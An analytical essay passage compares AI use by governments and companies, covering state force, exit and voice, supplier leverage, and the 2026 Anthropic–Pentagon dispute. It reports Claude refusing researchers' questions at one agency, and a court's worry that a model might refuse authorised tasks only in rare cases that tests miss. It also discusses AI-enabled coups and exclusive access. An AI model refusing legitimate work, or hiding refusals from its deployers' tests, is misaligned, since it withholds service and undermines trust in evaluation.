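Forethought favors closing the loophole that lets agencies buy personal data from brokers, and thinks Congress may be more willing to legislate on surveillance since the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. For now, the tax privacy law that stopped the IRS from sending addresses to ICE does not prevent ICE from buying the same addresses from a broker.

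## How a government differs from a company that uses AI

A data broker and ICE could use the same software on the same records to find out where a woman lives. The broker could sell her address, but it could not send officers to arrest her, as ICE could. The argument's fourth premise is that powers like arrest make automation more serious in a government than in a company.

This table compares a national government in a typical democracy with an ordinary company. The last column shows which one usually leaves people better protected.

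| | Government | Company | Better for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful force | Can arrest, imprison and seize property | Can use force only where the law allows, as when a guard removes a trespasser | Company |
| Data and payment | Can demand taxes, records and testimony | Needs a sale or consent, though many people click "agree" without reading | Company |
| Exit | People have to emigrate | Customers can switch or do without | Company, if it has rivals |
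| Competition | Has no rival police force or tax agency | Loses money when customers leave | Company, if it has rivals |
| Changing the rules | Can rewrite most of the laws that bind it | Can rewrite its own terms but has to lobby for a new law | Company |
| Disclosure | Often has to release records, with exceptions for security | Can keep most of its methods secret | Government |
| Reasons and appeals | Usually has to explain a decision and hear an appeal | Owes these only in some fields, such as lending | Government |
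| Removing leaders | Voters can do it | Shareholders can do it, but customers cannot | Government |

The comparison favors the company in five rows and the government in three, but some rows matter more than others. A right of appeal, for example, gives little protection if the government can abolish it or ignore the result.

### Who has the last word

Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state by its means because he thought its aims could not define it. In his account, a group of people is a state if others accept its claim to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits. For example, a bouncer who throws a drunk out of a nightclub is using a power that the state allows him and could take away.

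Companies rely on the state to use force for them. A landlord evicting a tenant or a bank recovering a loan may eventually have to ask a court, which sends officers. A government that replaced its officers with AI would no longer need their cooperation to force people to do things, but a company that replaced its whole staff with AI would still need the cooperation of courts and officers outside it.

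Automation lets companies act without the state's help more often. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of a leased car whose software disables it when the driver misses a payment. The bank once needed debt collectors and perhaps a judge to get the same result. But the driver can still sue, and if the bank loses and ignores the judgment, the state can seize its property.

Court judgments are harder to enforce against a government than against a company. In the United States, even the marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If a president ignores a court, the court depends on officials who will put the law ahead of their boss. Police and courts can stop a company's chief executive if the employees don't, but nobody with more force than the government can step in if its employees fail to stop a president.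 The check that employees provide therefore seems to matter most in government.

Weber did not expect civil servants to provide this check. He thought an official should object to an order she believed was wrong but, if her superior insisted, carry it out as conscientiously as if she agreed. The legal scholars writing in Lawfare read him more hopefully, as recognising that a bureaucracy is partly independent of its political leaders. His ideal official would at least make sure the leader heard the objection.

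A government can also change laws that restrict it, as Hungary did when it let police ban Pride marches and identify the people who attended. It usually needs a legislature's votes to do so, and constitutions and treaties make some rules harder to change. Automating the executive doesn't remove the need for those votes, but it may weaken a check on enforcement, because software could replace the people whose cooperation the government would otherwise need.

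### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Customers rely mostly on exit and citizens mostly on voice.

More exit is not always better. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who might have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railway's losses. Washington Monthly quotes his remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to create "some limited opportunities for exit" for their most troublesome critics. Governments have done this too. In 1976 East Germany let the singer Wolf Biermann, a prominent critic, travel to West Germany for a concert and then refused to let him back in.

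*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of Hirschman's book written fifty years later, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is either easy or impossible, but respond less in the cases between. By this reasoning, citizens who cannot leave can still put strong pressure on their leaders, because even the richest and best connected of them have to stay and demand something better.

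They can only do that if it is reasonably safe to complain. A company can delete a bad review from its own website, but it can't stop the customer from posting it elsewhere, suing or writing to her member of parliament. A government can watch the people who organise against it and charge them with minor offences. In Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan, reminding people that the state might be watching made them skip some sensitive questions. Cheap surveillance therefore lets a government make complaining risky for people who already find it hard to leave, whereas very few companies can make both difficult.

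### Duties that companies mostly escape

In everyday dealings, people often have more rights against a government than against a company. An agency that stops someone's benefits usually has to tell them why, keep a record and let them appeal. A shop can refuse to serve a customer for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and an online game company can close a player's account without giving a reason. Legislators have extended some of these duties to companies. US lenders must give their main reasons for turning down an application, and EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions by both companies and ministries.

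Governments often fail to meet their obligations to the public when they use AI. US agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses, but Sanders and Schneier found that the descriptions are typically one sentence long and that agencies generally don't consult the public. According to Brookings, agencies left out some of the required information about managing risks for more than 85% of their deployed high-impact systems. The list also leaves out the Defense Department, which has more force at its disposal than any other part of the government.

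People with a right to an explanation may still have little chance of compensation. The scholars in Lawfare warn that AI systems could act too quickly for a court to stop them, leaving people to seek a remedy afterwards, and that such remedies are especially hard to get from the federal government.

The strongest point in a democracy's favour is that voters can remove their leaders without owning shares. A company's customers have no vote on who runs it, and sometimes the other shareholders have no effective vote either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. An elected government is easier to remove than Zuckerberg, as long as soldiers and officials would stop obeying a president who refused to leave after losing an election. In a company, the police could remove a chief executive who refused to leave after losing his job.

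### What, how and who

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, separates three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how people exercise it, and who has the right to exercise it. A good answer to one does not settle the others. A kind and efficient dictator, for example, would use power for good ends without having the right to exercise it.

Suppose a housing ministry and a private landlord each use AI to rank people who want a flat.

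A private landlord may rank applicants by how reliably they will pay, because the law lets him seek a profit. A housing ministry may pursue only the aims the law gives it, such as housing the people in greatest need. Moving the governing party's supporters up the list would be an abuse, even if those families needed homes.

The ministry also has to follow a fair procedure. Lazar draws his standards from the rule of law. They require treating like cases alike, letting people understand and contest decisions, and reviewing and if necessary dismissing anyone who keeps misusing the power. The landlord has to obey discrimination law but can usually choose between two good applicants on a whim. Lazar accepts that not every use of AI has to meet standards this strict. He applies them to governing, which he defines as setting and enforcing rules for other people, and he thinks both companies and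 states do this.

The landlord's right to choose comes from owning the flat, and the ministry's comes from a law that elected representatives passed. Lazar argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. A landlord with three flats needs no public mandate, but ownership would justify his right to choose much less well if he owned nearly every flat in the city.

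Covid contact tracing is Lazar's best example of a company failing this last test. Apps could warn people who had been near an infected person, but to work properly on most phones they had to use a Bluetooth system designed by Apple and Google. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed information to human contact tracers. Lazar says even if this was the right balance, public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice.

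Someone worried about concentrated state power could reasonably welcome Apple and Google's design, which made it harder for any government to build a central record of who had met whom. The United Kingdom abandoned the centralised app it was developing in June 2020, partly because it worked poorly on iPhones. Apple and Google had no democratic mandate, but they provided an outside check on governments, including some that had no democratic mandate either. Lazar's three questions help identify this conflict between the companies' lack of a mandate and their value as a check, but they don't resolve it.

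They also leave open how much harm someone could do if the answers were bad. To judge this, Lazar looks at the *degree* of power, meaning how much one party can do to another, and its *scope*, meaning how much of the other's life it covers. A government that can imprison people and tax nearly everything they earn scores very high on both. He calls the number of people subject to the power its *concentration*. By this definition, Zuckerberg's power to change what billions of people see on Facebook is highly concentrated, even if he needs many engineers to do it.

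### The same software in different hands

Suppose a bank and a benefits agency buy the same fraud model, which wrongly flags 1% of honest people. When it flags a bank customer, the bank closes her account, and she may be unable to pay her rent that week. She can apply to other banks. If five banks use different models whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly flag her is 1 in 10 billion. If all five use the same model and the same data, the chance is 1%, and switching banks does not help her. Her ability to switch therefore depends on banks using different software as well as on there being several banks.

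When an AI model flags a benefit claimant, the agency stops her income, and no other agency will pay it. The agency may also demand that she repay past benefits, take the money from her wages and refer her for prosecution. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed how much harm this can do. An agency also has less financial reason than a bank to fix its mistakes, because it saves money when it wrongly rejects a claim, whereas a bank loses business when it turns away good customers. However, the claimant can appeal and ask to see her file, while a bank may tell a flagged customer nothing, because laws against money laundering can forbid it to reveal that it reported her.

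**Face recognition.** For years the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged customers, and staff followed them, told them to leave or called the police. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, a government regulator, barred the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance. Detroit's police made a similar mistake in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams after a false match and held him for about 30 hours.

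When face recognition misidentifies someone, a shop can humiliate them and, at worst, call the police, but the police can lock them up. Robert Williams sued Detroit after its police wrongly arrested him over a false match, and in 2024 the city agreed to restrict how its officers use face recognition. But the lawsuit worked because Detroit was willing to settle and abide by the agreement.

Lazar notes that businesses using Microsoft's Office 365 can have software scan employees' messages for rule violations. A government could do the same to its own staff, and it would make little difference to the employee. Either employer could dismiss her, and she could look for another job. In the United States, a civil servant even has some constitutional protection against her employer that a private employee lacks.

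Government and corporate monitoring of staff differ in how they affect people outside the organization. If a retailer catches an employee about to talk to a journalist, the public may not learn that the retailer cheated its suppliers, though a regulator could still demand its records. If an interior ministry catches an officer about to reveal an unlawful order, the people named in that order may lose their only warning. Monitoring the staff of a public museum would not create this danger, even though the museum belongs to the government.

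### A platform, a prison and a weather service

A seller who earns her living on a dominant online marketplace can lose most of her income if its software closes her shop. She can't easily leave, didn't elect the people who wrote the rules, and may get no explanation. By Lazar's standards, the company is governing her and owes her much of what a ministry would. The EU's Digital Services Act moves in this direction by requiring platforms to give reasons when they restrict users and requiring most of them to handle complaints.

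Still, the marketplace can't imprison her, and its power covers only part of her life. A legislature can also regulate the company, fine it or break it up. The company may lobby hard against this, but if it loses it has to comply.

In a private prison, the guards work for a company, but the prisoners face force every day and cannot leave. If the company's AI decided who went into solitary confinement, it would be exercising the state's power with the state's permission. Company ownership can make this power harder to check, because public records laws often don't cover contractors. But it can also make abuses easier to stop, since a government may find it simpler to cancel a contract than to reform its own prison service.

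In 2009, Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law allowing a privately run prison. It held that imprisonment by a profit-seeking company violated prisoners' liberty and dignity even if the company treated them well, so the problem, in Lazar's terms, was who exercised the power.

A government that uses AI in a public weather service doesn't force anybody to do anything. People can ignore its forecast or consult a private one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 23 states fund, began running an AI model alongside its conventional one in 2025, and it is hard to see how this threatened anybody's freedom.

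Even forecasters can sometimes act as an internal check. In September 2019 President Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states. Within about 20 minutes, the weather service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, publicly said that the storm would not hit the state. The service's parent agency later issued an unsigned statement criticising the office. An automated service under central control might have repeated the president's claim or said nothing. Losing that correction would have mattered, but much less than losing the people who can refuse to make an arrest.

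Ownership explains very little of the danger in these cases, since the prison is private and dangerous while the weather service is public and mostly harmless. The power to use force explains most of it, especially when no stronger body can stop whoever holds that power. People's inability to leave comes next, because it makes the marketplace's decisions so damaging. Compelling people to hand over data and money matters mainly because it makes force easier to use and leaving harder. Requirements to give reasons, keep records and allow appeals can limit all of these powers, but only if somebody can enforce them. The fourth premise is therefore sound for police, prisons, armies, tax collection and immigration control, and weak for much else that governments do.

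### Internal checks in a company

A chief executive also depends on other people to carry out decisions. Weber thought that the modern state and the capitalist company developed in parallel. Rulers took control of weapons and offices from nobles who had owned them, and employers took over production from independent producers. In both cases, staff came to work with equipment they did not own. Because governments and companies own the equipment, both can automate it.

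Employees can act as a check on a company, as happened at the blood-testing company Theranos. In 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, wrote to a federal regulator about its unreliable tests. Inspectors found serious problems, and the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, later went to prison for defrauding investors. If obedient software had run the laboratory, perhaps no employee would have seen the failed quality checks. But Cheung's complaint was effective because the regulator did not answer to Holmes. An official who reports her own ministry depends on another part of the same state to act.

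Forethought agrees, in a footnote to its 2026 policy paper, that AI could also remove the human checks on the people who run companies, and says that this needs a response too. It still treats government as a special case because of its "sheer size" and its monopoly on legitimate violence. Size is the weaker reason. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, far more than many national governments, and nobody expects its managers to attempt a coup. Size matters when combined with force, because a large state can use force on everyone in the country at once.

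### Who is adopting AI faster

How urgent this is depends partly on how fast governments are adopting AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of US firms used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year. Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026).

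The Census survey does not cover government agencies. The best available comparison comes from the polling company Gallup, which puts the same question to employees in both sectors. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports these results for the last quarter of 2025:

| Share of US employees | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
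| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

Comparing the 22% of firms with the 43% of public employees doesn't show that government is far ahead, because the Census figure counts a café with four employees as much as a bank with 40,000. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of 37% for those with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The rate was 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, which are much more like a ministry than a café is.

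The bureau also changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function, including office work such as drafting emails. Some of the apparent growth since earlier surveys comes from the new wording.

Gallup's comparison is fairer because it counts people in both sectors, but it probably makes the government look better than a comparison of similar jobs would. Office workers use AI more than most, and Makridis notes that the private sector has a lower concentration of white-collar jobs. In finance, 40% of employees use AI frequently, compared with 19% in retail. A government office may therefore be well behind a similar private one, even though the sector averages are close. The figures also go out of date quickly. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that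 by February 2026 half of all US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

None of these surveys measures how much control leaders gain. A tax official who asks a chatbot to improve a letter counts as a user, but her use gives the head of her agency no new power. The lower share of public employees who see a clear strategy suggests that much of their use is like this.

Firms and governments also use AI for different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among firms in the Census survey that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any. About one firm in ten answered the survey, so these shares may not be exact. Tran adds that only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of AI.

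The US government's list of AI uses has more sensitive entries. Brookings counts 170 law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, 54% of the department's total, and 86 at Homeland Security, or 36%. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, or 52% of the agency's total, support benefits and other services. Many entries on the list are still plans or pilots. A government could therefore use less AI than business does and still raise more serious questions about power, because one system that helps decide whom to arrest matters more than many that write advertisements.

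### The risks of adopting AI slowly

Some of the delay in government comes from caution, but much of it has little to do with protecting anyone. Brookings lists slow hiring, salaries below private-sector levels, and a budget process that begins a year and a half before the money becomes available. By the time an agency can pay for a system, a better one may have replaced it. Many of the AI specialists agencies hired in 2024 were still on probation in early 2025, which made them easy to dismiss when the administration cut staff.

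When a government adopts AI slowly, claimants wait longer and regulators struggle to supervise companies that work much faster than they do. A government that has fallen behind may also try to catch up in an emergency, when it has few experts, little bargaining power and no time for testing. An agency that starts early can try a system on simple cases, find its faults and train people to know when to distrust it. Forethought accepts part of this case for early adoption. It warns that safeguards could slow adoption and that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy does not survive foreign competition, so it prefers rules that add real protection without giving up much capability.

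The risk of a rushed rollout later is a good reason for governments to start early with work such as forecasting, answering questions and clearing backlogs of claims, with proper appeals. It is a weaker reason to automate arrests or military command, where mistakes are hard to undo and the people replaced may be the last ones able to refuse orders. Gradual adoption can also remove an internal check so slowly that nobody has to decide to give it up.

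Speed also matters because the parts of a government adopt AI at different speeds. According to a Lawfare article, the executive has more work to automate than Congress or the courts and can act more quickly. If a ministry can issue a million decisions a month while judges still read each appeal themselves, the judges will have less control over the ministry than before, even if every decision is open to appeal.

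## Whether companies gain the power instead

A ministry that replaces officials with AI usually buys the AI from a company, so the minister then depends on the company's cooperation instead of the officials'. One could therefore object to the argument about state power that companies are perhaps the ones to worry about, because they will do most of the automating, own the systems that governments rely on and have the most capable models first.

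### When a state needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary business automation could weaken citizens even if no government ever automated an office. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without human work. That dependence means those in charge have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing. The protection it gives people is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

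A state depends on its citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, and taxation depends on most people paying without police enforcement. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why governments became more responsive. Rulers who needed skilled workers and motivated armies paid for schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later.

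AI could gradually shift power to companies. A firm that keeps people in every decision would lose business to rivals that don't, because AI works around the clock, costs little to copy and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. As firms replaced workers, labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, would fall. The government would then have to raise more of its money from companies that run AI, and would have less reason to care what everyone else thinks. Those companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

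In the 2024 financial year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. If a government raises $80 billion from wages and household spending and $20 billion from company profits, a protest that shuts down half of all work and shopping for a year loses it $40 billion, even before counting lost profits. If AI firms later supply $85 billion and everyone else $15 billion, the government loses $7.5 billion from the same protest, so it can wait for the protesters to give up.

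Private firms drive this process, whereas a government's own use of AI removes the officials who could refuse an order. A state could lose both restraints:

| | People do most official work | AI does most official work |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' work funds the state | Officials can refuse, and the public can withhold work and taxes | The public can withhold work and taxes, but few officials can refuse |
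| AI profits fund the state | Officials can refuse, but a strike costs the state little | Few officials can refuse, and a strike costs the state little |

The internal check could disappear much sooner than the fiscal one, since one ministry can automate in a few years, while tax revenue won't change until the whole economy does. Very few US employers have cut jobs because of AI so far, so the fiscal effect is still a forecast.

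Pensioners do not fit the fiscal argument well. They earn no wages, do not serve in the army and cost the state a lot, yet democratic governments rarely dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote. If votes alone can protect people, a state could live on AI profits and still look after everyone. The likely reply is that governments respect elections partly because they need the people who would strike or rebel if they didn't. Pensioners live among millions of such people, so their safety is weak evidence about a country where hardly anybody's work is needed.

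### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

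The United Arab Emirates is an especially close parallel because it hardly needs its citizens' labour either. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and the state collects no personal income tax. Citizens receive generous public services, but they may not form political parties and can vote for only half the members of an advisory council. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for an economy in which people live well but have less and less influence. The UAE still needs its citizens to some extent, since it made military service compulsory for men in 2014.

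Other rulers share less of the money. Equatorial Guinea has produced a lot of oil since the 1990s, but much of its population is poor, and President Teodoro Obiang has held power since 1979. Bahrain's security forces recruit many foreigners, and in March 2011 Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support the government as it crushed mass protests. Foreign soldiers have few relatives among the protesters they face, and robots would have none.

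But resource wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It still taxes wages heavily, and it puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, although diamonds have paid for much of its government. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had ruled throughout.

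In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Many oil states were autocracies before they had oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. On this evidence, not needing citizens' taxes helps an autocracy last but does not usually turn a democracy into an autocracy.

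If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money frees a ruler from depending on the public only when the state collects it. Governments own most of the world's oil, but private companies own nearly all the leading AI models and can move their profits abroad. A state that relied on AI profits for its revenue might need few of its citizens, but it would depend heavily on a small number of companies.

Ireland is already in a mild version of this position, because ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. The Irish government argued in court that Apple did not owe the money, and finally lost in 2024. It said it was defending its tax system, but it probably would not have fought for eight years if Apple were a small taxpayer.

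### What a supplier can control

A company can also gain leverage over a government by selling to it. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the push to put AI everywhere gives AI companies and the people who run them power well beyond their wealth. A few firms own the cloud computing, the data and the routes to customers that most other AI businesses depend on. By this reasoning, an agency that automates to save money may be handing part of its authority to those firms.

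A supplier decides what its model will refuse to do and when to withdraw an old version, and its terms can forbid some uses. An agency that has built its files, instructions and staff training around one product has to redo that work if it switches, so the supplier can raise the price. If switching costs $3 million and the contract lasts three years, the supplier can charge almost $1 million a year more than a rival before the agency would save money by leaving. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, so the agencies would negotiate the next price after their staff had got used to the product.

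Microsoft had done something similar, according to a 2024 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. From 2021 it gave federal agencies free security upgrades and sent consultants to install them. When the free period ended, agencies paid for the upgraded product because switching would have been expensive and disruptive. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request for better security.

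A company that runs a service itself can also withhold it. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A foreign supplier may also have to obey its own government. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, which later decided to move to German software.

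An AI model gives its developer less control if the customer runs its own copy. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic's model, Claude, is on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what officials type. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic therefore has most of its influence before delivery, through what it trains the model to do and what it writes into the contract.

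The same dispute is a documented case of dependence on a supplier. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it almost at once, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself about six months, but Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was still under way. The military used Claude in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon had other companies to turn to, but replacing Claude in the most sensitive work was slow. A supplier that takes seven months to replace would have much more leverage over a government fighting a war than over one processing a backlog of benefit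 claims.

### Who has the best model first

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups also warns about *exclusive access*, in which a small group can use a powerful AI system that nobody else has. A company always has exclusive access to its new model for a while, because it builds and tests the model before anyone else can use it. Its executives could extend that period by keeping the model in-house.

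Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, is a recent example of a company having a capability before the government did. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave anyone outside the company access, and announced a limited programme for defenders on 7 April 2026.

Anthropic still decides which public bodies may use Mythos. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that US public-sector security teams can now run Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, but only if they pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions. In an earlier pilot, some participants reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, work that used to take a larger team several months.

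The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how serious they were or how many have been fixed. But a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Anyone with sole access to such a model could have a considerable advantage, at least until a rival caught up.

Even with the best model, a chief executive would have no police or army, and would depend on electricity and data centres that a government can seize. The danger grows if state and company power combine. A president could offer a company contracts and protection from regulators in return for models that nobody else gets, or use emergency law to demand them. One person can also hold positions in both government and a company, as Elon Musk did in early 2025 when he led DOGE's work while running the AI company xAI. That July, xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.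 No public evidence suggests that Musk's two roles gave the White House a model that others lacked.

As long as the government and AI companies stay separate, a president who wants the best AI has to persuade the company that owns it, and that company needs the government's permission to do business. If the two joined forces, they might need very few other people. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how well this separation works.

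### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

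Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, citing agencies that bought personal data without a warrant. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, which he thought might one day prove essential, because current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help improve them. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

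Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

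Anthropic refused. Trump announced the government-wide ban that afternoon, and Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

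### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on sabotage of military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two judges to one |
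| Effect | Against the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon first said Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped this and said the company might tamper with a future version. The day after the department formally labelled Anthropic a risk, an under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed the company to say a deal was "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using Claude.

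The appeals court in Washington was more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against court control of military AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in September the majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law concerned a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

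The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had examined what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, thought that the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

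The rulings can be reconciled because Lin found that Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, while the appeals court was worried about the next model, which Anthropic does decide how to train. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that refused a common task, but they might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. The same risk applies to any supplier's model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's ban on Claude in defence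 work stands, but other agencies may use it.

### Elected officials and a private supplier

The government's best argument is that an elected president should decide how the military lawfully uses AI, rather than Amodei, whom nobody outside the company chose. If a supplier can forbid a lawful military use it disagrees with, another supplier could refuse to let a future government use its software to enforce tax or environmental law. No commander would want to depend on a supplier's permission, but Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

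Anthropic's best argument is that it only declined to sell something. A company that refuses to make a weapon does not stop the government from buying it elsewhere. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The government could have dealt with the disagreement by not renewing the contract. Instead, it tried to cut the company off from every defence contractor, which warned other suppliers not to object. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment.

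As with Apple and Google's covid system, a company without a public mandate was limiting a government that had one. But both of the uses Anthropic ruled out would have helped a government do without people who might refuse: the analysts who read intercepted messages and the soldiers who decide whether to fire. Someone worried about concentrated power could therefore support Anthropic's limits and still think Congress should set them, because a company can drop its terms as easily as it adopted them.

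The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. But Lin's order records as an undisputed fact that only two restrictions remained, and Amodei's statement lists operational planning among the jobs Claude already did for the military. Michael may have been describing older terms, or reading the limit on autonomous weapons very broadly.

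### Who could constrain whom

A supplier with a model that nobody else can match has leverage even over a government that is trying to punish it. Anthropic kept control of its product. The government threatened to force the company to supply Claude without the limits but excluded it instead. Even then, the government still wanted Anthropic's best work. Within weeks of the ban, White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.

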